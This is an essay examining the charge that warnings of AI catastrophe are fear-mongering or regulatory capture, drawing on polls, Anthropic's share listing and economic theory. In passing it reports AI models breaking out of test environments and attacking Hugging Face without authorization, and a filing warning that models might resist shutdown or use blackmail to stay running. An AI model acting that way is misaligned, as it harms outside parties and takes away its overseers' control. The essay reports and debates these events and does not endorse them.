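# Are warnings of AI catastrophe self-interested? The charge of fear-mongering and the case that AI's productivity gains outweigh the risk

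## The warnings, the accusation and the terms of the dispute

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe warning is a public statement that AI could kill or permanently disempower most or all of humanity. Examples include "AI could wipe us out within ten years" and the claim that people might survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines. Researchers who study such dangers also use a wider term, existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risks also include an asteroid big enough to end the species and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

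Many people make the fear-mongering charge, which is that those who give these warnings exaggerate the danger to gain money, attention or power. They might say, for example, that an AI company talks about extinction to impress investors. People who make the charge often also hold the dominant-upside view, which is that AI multiplies productivity and its total benefit will far exceed its harm. Those who hold this view tend to compare AI with electricity, which has killed many people but which almost nobody would give up.

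The charge of fear-mongering is separate from the argument that AI's productivity gains outweigh the risk. A critic who thinks the warnings are dishonest can also think AI is overrated, and an optimist who wants faster AI development can still believe the warners are sincere.

### How the warnings became public

The fear is old. An essay in the British magazine *Prospect* traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play about rebellious factory-made workers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It became a prominent political issue in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than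 GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilization. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and two of the best-known academics in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories kept training their models.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the second text, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The list in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's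 highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The three chief executives gave the fear-mongering charge much of its force by signing, since they were warning the public about something they were building and selling.

### September 2026

A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 revived the argument. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to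 support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development.

On Tuesday 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (an AI more capable than the cleverest people) and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that this belief is not a marketing stunt. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that little in the post was new.

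Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger put the chance at greater than 10% within the next decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* records two qualifications that got less notice: the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not the company's, and Hubinger called the risk from models then available low.

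In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of AI agents would do. The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models, and wrote that the 2023 idea of a pause had "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

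Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would adopt the outside evaluators too. Musk, who heads SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports both replies. Musk's version is much weaker than Amodei's, because companies could still build dangerous models as long as they didn't release them.

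President Trump rejected the idea within a day. At a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September, he spoke of "negative forces" who predicted things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). That Monday he went further on Truth Social. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a Trojan horse" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

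Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most of the industry's large models, took the same side in a CBS interview that month. He said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He also said that people issuing such warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that "I don't know what their motives are" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

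A truce of sorts came on 29 September, when Trump, Amodei, Huang and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee it all. None of the four concerns the speed of development. Trump called the accord morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or means of enforcement.

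### Money, attention and power

Accusers often run three alleged motives together. They work in different ways.

The financial accusation is that warnings raise a company's value, because when a chief executive says a product could overpower humanity, investors may conclude that it is extraordinarily powerful. The timing in 2026 was awkward for those giving the warnings. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Huang has also suggested that some of the talk of doom drums up business for the cybersecurity industry, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*.

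People who warn about AI can be rewarded with attention, such as a book deal, an invitation to testify or an audience of millions, even if they have no product to sell. That attention can also benefit the industry without anyone intending it. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats, and so advertises, inflated claims about a technology. If a journalist warns that a chatbot can talk any voter into anything, and it can't, the journalist has given its maker free publicity. Unlike the other accusations, the charge of criti-hype doesn't require bad faith.

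The allegation about power is that warnings might lead to regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the firms they are meant to control. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, kept new airlines out of the major routes for decades, to the benefit of the incumbents, the large, established airlines already flying them. Similarly, if a licence to train AI models cost $50 million a year, OpenAI could pay but a ten-person start-up could not. This is the suspicion behind Vance's Trojan horse, and David Sacks had levelled it at Anthropic in 2025 while he was the White House's AI adviser. Huang instead alleges that the companies are asking for relief from the liability laws that already bind them.

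Amodei's essay acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

### Who warns and who accuses

The same motive does not fit everyone who gives a warning, and accusers have interests too.

| Group | Examples | What they might gain if people believe them |
|---|---|---|
| **Warners** | | |
| Company heads | Amodei, Altman, Musk | A higher valuation, influence over new rules |
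| Employees | Hubinger; the signers of the July 2026 letter | Stock in the employer, a stronger hand for safety teams |
| People who resigned | Coxon; Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | Public notice |
| Academics | Bengio, Russell | Standing, research money |
| Campaigners | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety | Donations, members, political influence |
| **Accusers** | | |
| Chip and investment interests | Huang; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen | Continued spending on chips and AI companies |
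| Government officials | Trump, Vance, Sacks | Economic growth, a lead over China |
| Critics on the left | The linguist Emily Bender; Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy | Attention for the harms they study |
| AI researchers who think the fears unscientific | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Standing, freedom to build |

Some people belong in two rows. Hinton is an academic who also resigned. He has called estimates of the danger, including his own, a "wild guess". Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic stock by leaving but still holds shares in OpenAI. People who resign also differ in the warnings they give. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and left earlier in 2026, wrote of a "world in peril" in a letter that NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* calls cryptic.

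The accusers agree on little besides the accusation. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and wants no new rules. Bender and Stilgoe, whose views appear in Prospect, think the industry's account of its own powers is part of the problem. Bender complains that reporters treat only people inside the industry as experts, whether they are boosters or doomers. Stilgoe argues that rules written for "a future fantasy" distract governments from the power that AI companies hold now. This is an argument for more regulation, aimed at present harms such as lost jobs and stolen work. Proving that AI is powerful would therefore answer Bender in part, but Trump already believes it.

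The dispute crosses party lines. In mid-September the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both due to attend a Washington assembly on keeping AI in the service of people.

### Three questions

Much of this dispute is about what a speaker's motive shows about a claim. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 90 of every 100 fires and on 1 of every 100 nights without one. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so the alarm is strong evidence of a fire. An alarm that sounds every night has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. Accusers think a company head's warning is close to the second kind, because the company head would be almost as likely to give it if it were false. Even if they are right, an uninformative warning is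 not evidence that AI is safe.

The sides also differ over how large the productivity gains from AI are. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a baker who goes from 10 loaves an hour to 12 has raised it by 20 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. If the baker made the extra loaves only by buying an expensive oven, labour productivity has risen but TFP may not have. The distinction matters for AI because companies are spending enormous sums on chips and data centers to get their gains.

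The remaining question is whether a large gain outweighs a small chance of catastrophe. The break-even risk is the chance of catastrophe at which AI's expected gain and expected loss are equal. If G is the gain if all goes well, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and p is the chance of catastrophe, they are equal when (1 − p) × G = p × L, so the break-even risk is G / (G + L). For example, a bet that wins £1 or loses £49 breaks even at a 2 percent chance of losing. At Huang's 0 percent, any gain is enough to justify going ahead. At 10 percent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, the gain must be at least a ninth of the loss.

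## The claim that warnings advertise the product and win attention

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells the public that AI could kill everyone. Many people will conclude that the technology must be extremely capable, because a weak one couldn't do that. If it is that capable, it can presumably also do work that businesses pay for, such as answering customers, writing reports and fixing software. So businesses buy more of it, and investors who expect those sales pay more for a share of the company. On this account, a catastrophe warning advertises the product even if everyone involved is honest and nobody wants that result.

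Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI by making it sound powerful. He notes that AI companies have spent vast sums on a business whose profits are still speculative, and argues that they will earn the money back only if people use AI for almost all their mental work. People will do that only if they think the technology is very good, and a machine that could end the human race, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Serazio counts the warnings of Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and accepts that the danger may also be real.

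Richard Seymour makes the case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the warnings criti-hype, in Lee Vinsel's sense, and traces the hype to the word "goal". Safety researchers say that a model might acquire the goal of staying switched on. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his account, researchers notice a regular pattern in what the model does and call it a goal, which is harmless shorthand. They then treat the shorthand as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as hiding from the model's makers or gathering resources, and so end up describing software as a schemer.

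The thermostat is the weak part of this argument. A program that reliably behaves as if it wanted to stay on is a problem for whoever needs to turn it off, whatever is going on inside it. According to the summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour regards the attack on Hugging Face as programs doing what OpenAI had set them up to do, since OpenAI had given them tools and loosened their restrictions for a test. But OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company, and at first neither company knew that they had, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes. Seymour also lists OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the industry's inflated claims. Part of the complaint is that OpenAI built on the work of two mathematicians, which OpenAI denies.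 That dispute is about credit, and the result stands because a computer has checked the proof. Criti-hype requires inflated claims, so someone who repeats a true claim about a powerful machine is only reporting it.

Seymour better explains why people who fear AI go on building it. "The risk is the justification," he writes, because if careful people hold back, careless ones will get there first. Fear of this kind has raised money directly, without investors having to infer that an AI capable of causing extinction could also do office work. Musk and other early backers of OpenAI founded it in 2015 partly because they feared DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Amodei and six others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely, and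 that they soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Some of Anthropic's first money therefore came from people who were worried about AI. This is close to what the accusers allege, except that these investors already shared the fear.

Emily Bender complains that reporters treat only industry insiders as experts, which helps to explain how a warning becomes publicity. Prospect describes an interview on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a risk above 10 percent was "not unreasonable" and the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." A presenter who can't question such a claim can only pass it on to the audience. Bender's criticism of the interview is fair, but it doesn't address whether Hinton's claim is true, which someone with the right knowledge could still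 have tested on air.

The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* goes further than Serazio or Seymour, alleging that the industry habitually issues such warnings because they excite investors, and that enormous fundraising tends to follow them. The timing proves little, because AI companies have raised money so often since 2023 that almost any warning, product launch or lawsuit comes shortly before a funding round.

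### Whether frightened people think AI is useful

If the advertising account is right, people who believe that AI is dangerous should also tend to believe that it is useful. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 allows a rough check. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, but only 34 percent saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. So at least 39 percent saw a high risk of hacking but not a big chance of easier everyday tasks.

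The party figures show the same pattern. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40 percent to 24 percent). They were also less likely to think AI was good for them personally, with 55 percent calling it bad for them while 57 percent of Republicans called it good for them. Party loyalty could explain both gaps, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an advertiser would hope for the opposite.

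Pollsters also surveyed Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Politico's survey produced the widely quoted figure that 63 percent see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought destruction almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers trust in the companies.

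| Poll (2026) | The danger | The companies and the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September, 1,277 adults | 39% say AI is having a negative effect on society, 11% a positive one | 73% worry that companies do too little to prevent serious harm; 55% call a slowdown good, 13% bad |
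| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 33% see a high risk of human extinction | About two-thirds oppose building new data centers |

The share of people who fear extinction ranges from a third to nearly three-quarters across polls, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easy to agree with, while ABC asked whether the risk was high. Answers about the companies are more consistent. Most people want somebody other than the companies to check on safety, and 86 percent told Quinnipiac that they support independent safety standards even if these slow development. But very few of the 2,051 adults in a CBS/YouGov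 survey wanted to stop AI altogether. Those who didn't chiefly think the US has to compete with China and hope for medical discoveries (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

If the companies meant the warnings as advertising, the public has believed the warnings and turned against the companies. That hurts an industry that needs land, electricity and friendly legislators. But people can buy from a company they dislike. Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, found that 51 percent of Americans used AI for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 percent. A defender of the advertising account can point to use and fear growing together, though the simpler explanation is that the tools improved and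 many of them were free to try.

The September warnings seem to have changed public opinion little. In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of that month, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, about the same as in March, although Coxon had resigned in between.

### Investors and Anthropic's share listing

The people who make the charge can answer that the warnings were aimed at investors and corporate customers, not ordinary voters. Those two groups decide what an AI company is worth, and they may find a frightening product attractive even when the public doesn't.

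Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claim that talk of existential risk increases investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, which then gave people more reason to worry. They also pointed out that many warnings don't portray AI as all-powerful. A warning that a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen implies only that it can provide useful information and may give it to the wrong people, so investors would learn little from the warning about the chatbot's value. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so the paper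 comes partly from a group accused of fear-mongering. The paper also reports only a lack of evidence for an effect on investment, which doesn't show that there is none.

Anthropic, which talks about catastrophe more than any of its rivals, went public in November 2026. A year earlier, when the company was worth $183 billion, some people in Silicon Valley were already saying that its CEO, Dario Amodei, overhyped the risks to help the business. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported his reply that "some of the things just can be verified now" and that the rest would depend on the future.

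Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, raising $81.3 billion. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total past $107 billion. The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported as a value of $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, the shares already issued were worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

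The accusers are right that the financial motive is large. Amodei and the six other founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and thousands of current and former employees are now millionaires on paper.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) traces prospective buyers' estimates of the company's value in the weeks before the sale. In early October, when the September warnings were still fresh, they put a fair value at up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they cut this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. A 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November lowered it again, to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion. Press reports had already mentioned $2 trillion when Coxon resigned, so the largest wave of catastrophe warnings to date did not visibly raise the estimate, which later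 fell on ordinary financial news.

The rise in Anthropic's valuation over the longer period can also be explained by revenue growth, without fear. The valuation rose about eightfold in a year, from $183 billion to about $1.5 trillion, while revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure for the same half of 2025. Anyone who thinks fear inflated the price has to show either that the price would otherwise have risen much less than revenue, or that fear brought in the revenue. Much of the revenue comes from Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and a programmer can find out in an afternoon whether it works.

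Anthropic's IPO filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, another recent listing, used 38 of more than 250. Companies going public commonly list many risks because the law requires them to tell investors what might hurt the investment. Few mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Anthropic did, and it added that its models might resist shutdown or try blackmail to stay in operation. It also warned that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

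The lawyers who drafted those pages treated danger as a threat to the business. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the filing warned that a serious incident could bring public anger, stricter regulation and damage to the company's name, even if a competitor's model caused it. The founders' letter to shareholders, in the same filing, is closer to what Serazio and Seymour describe. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," the founders wrote, and "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." They added that they had founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. These sentences present danger as a sign of the product's power and a reason to prefer Anthropic, and the founders were selling shares when they wrote them.

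### What a test of "fear sells" would need

The main difficulty is separating the effect of a warning from that of the news that comes with it. The warnings of 2026 followed real attacks by AI models, so an investor who decided that AI was more capable than expected may have been reacting to the attacks rather than the warnings.

An experiment could test whether warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. Researchers would recruit several thousand people who buy software for companies and divide them at random into four groups. The first would read a warning of extinction from an employee of an AI company, and the second a plain account of what the same company's model can do. The third would read the same warning from a university scientist with no stake in the company, and the fourth an article about something else. Everyone would then say how capable they thought the model was and how much they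 would pay for it, preferably with real money or at least a real trial subscription. If the first group paid more than the second, the warning would be a better advertisement than the plain account. If the third group paid as much as the first, it would not matter that the warning came from an insider.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, an economist could test how warnings affect investors by measuring how the share price moves, relative to the Nasdaq, in the hours after each prominent warning. The test would need dozens of warnings, a rule fixed in advance for choosing them, and a way to exclude days on which a company also released a model or reported earnings. A few weeks of trading provide far too little data.

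Nvidia is one of the most valuable companies in the world and its chief executive ridicules the warnings, so an AI business can attract investors without them. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In the commercials, AI organizes book clubs and helps with a eulogy. Companies choose to reassure people in the advertising they pay for, which suggests that their marketing departments don't think fear appeals to ordinary customers. The companies may still welcome frightening news coverage, which is free.

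Brad Bushman and Angela Stack reported in 1996 that labels warning of violence made people more interested in watching violent television programmes, which is known as the forbidden fruit effect. This effect probably doesn't transfer well to AI. People choose violent programmes for the thrill and can switch them off, whereas a finance director choosing software for 3,000 employees isn't looking for a thrill, and if the warning is true, the catastrophe will reach the company whether or not it buys the software.

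### Attention, careers and donations

Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell to businesses. Critics who call the warnings self-interested suggest that these people benefit from the attention instead. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this incentive in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in The Batch for Halloween 2024. Some of the incentives he lists are commercial, including investors' interest and rules that burden competitors. But he also says that fear is an easy way to get people talking about you, and that it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours.

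Ng then describes how a sincere person might gradually become an alarmist. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets attention or praise for it, then makes a slightly stronger statement and gets more. After a few rounds, what psychologists call commitment and consistency bias takes over, and people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said in public. For example, a professor might tell a small podcast that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, and later tell a large one that it is 20 percent. Returning to 5 percent would mean disappointing a new audience and admitting a mistake.

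Ng offers this as personal observation, names nobody and gives no data. A researcher could check it by following the same people's estimates over several years and comparing those who became famous for their warnings with equally qualified people who answered anonymous surveys. Rising estimates alone wouldn't be enough, because AI has become much more capable and a careful observer with no audience might have raised an estimate too. The process Ng describes could also work in the other direction, since someone who has spent years calling the danger science fiction also has followers and a record to defend. Ng declares a strong preference for open source AI, which strict safety rules might restrict, and advises readers to argue about policies instead of motives.

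Warnings of catastrophe do win attention. Coxon, a junior researcher little known outside the industry, reached a larger audience within two days of resigning than most heads of government ever do. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, turned the argument that superhuman AI would cause human extinction into a successful book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The opposite message wins attention too. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* the same year.

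Donors pay for much of the campaigning. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has supported the Center for AI Safety and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. A critic can reasonably say that this money shapes the debate. A safety group that concluded there was little to worry about would have trouble renewing its grants, and most people who work at such groups were worried about AI before they applied.

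The same is true of any organization with a cause, such as a charity that campaigns against asbestos, and it tells us little about how dangerous asbestos is. Donations also don't explain where the concern came from, since the donors gave because they were already concerned. But donations do bring some warnings more attention, and they help determine which dangers get full-time advocates.

### The distraction argument

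Warnings of extinction may take attention from other problems, which Seymour, like Jack Stilgoe, considers the real damage. In his account, unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation from harms happening now. Employers use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, even where the machines can't yet do the work. Data centers consume water and energy and may stand empty if investment collapses, and criminals use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail.

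Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument to test its parts. The first premise is that discourse about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if the discourse has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today. If both premises are true, it follows that the discourse is such a distraction.

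They doubt most of the first premise. Executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that the company worries about present embarrassments. Politicians have also addressed present harms. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

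The second premise assumes that attention is zero-sum, so that time spent on extinction is taken from discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about one risk can increase concern about another. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics, and funding for the organizations working on it, held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a government worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which would do little against an AI that seeks power. Their case is reasonable, but it rests on a few examples from 2023 and 2024, and a critic could pick others.

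Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, reading about catastrophe should make people care less about present harms such as biased hiring programs.

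The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people stayed concerned about present harms. Participants generally worried much more about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar pattern even at the height of the alarm, with 52 percent of Americans more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

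The experiments test how readers respond to a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage, or what happens in a legislature, where time is limited. People can worry about extinction and electricity bills at once, but a committee that spends its spring on one AI bill will probably not pass a second. The White House accord of 29 September is a better example for the critics than any that Swoboda and colleagues discuss. All four of its promised controls concern how companies oversee their own models, and none deals with wages, water or the power grid.

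## The claim that warnings seek rules that favour the large companies

People can also profit from a warning without selling anything, if it persuades a legislature to pass a law that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. The accusation of regulatory capture relies on this idea, which economists have discussed for more than fifty years. Whether it fits the AI companies depends on what they have asked lawmakers for.

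### Why a company might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry can seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes (butter producers would like less margarine) and fixed prices. He thought most industries would prefer control over entry to cash, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. In the 1960s American truckers were filing thousands of applications a year for interstate licences, while the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades. Stigler also showed how an older industry could use regulation to hold back a younger one. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway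 station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him. An article in ProMarket objects that Stigler's "as a rule" claims too much. The economist Sam Peltzman took a milder view, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), that even a rule that benefits the public can favour large firms, because they can spread the cost of complying. His examples are the safety tests for new drugs, which small innovators struggle to afford, and the banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks left the business. So if an AI safety law helped Anthropic against smaller rivals, that would not show that the law was bad.

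Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such laws win public support. In 1976 he had joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations, and he expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain why. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Because the Baptists make the moral case in public, the bootleggers don't have to argue for the laws themselves.

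Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, hire an auditor and publish reports, at a cost of $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. Complying would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion and 25 percent at a start-up with revenue of $40 million, which would probably close. If the law stopped even half a percent of the large company's sales from going to start-ups, it would protect $100 million of revenue for $10 million. The large company could therefore gain from lobbying for a law that costs it money.

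If the legislature exempts every developer with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing. The large company still pays $10 million, but this fixed cost no longer protects it by keeping small firms out. A developer just above $500 million pays about 2 percent of its revenue, which may discourage some firms from growing past the threshold.

### The charge

Andreessen (2023) applied Yandle's theory to AI a week after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. His essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, has a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". In his comparison, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers expect to profit once the government restricts it. He developed the comparison on a podcast that his own firm sponsors, using Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing (Fortune, 2023). He also wrote that big AI companies should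 be free to build as fast as they can but "not allowed to achieve regulatory capture" or to form a government-protected cartel (excerpted on buchman.co.il).

Critics outside the industry also suspected regulatory capture. In October 2023, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argued that Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules that would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. Their essay *AI Risks*, on the blog Schneier on Security, recommends firmer rules and a publicly run AI project, whereas Andreessen wanted the companies left alone.

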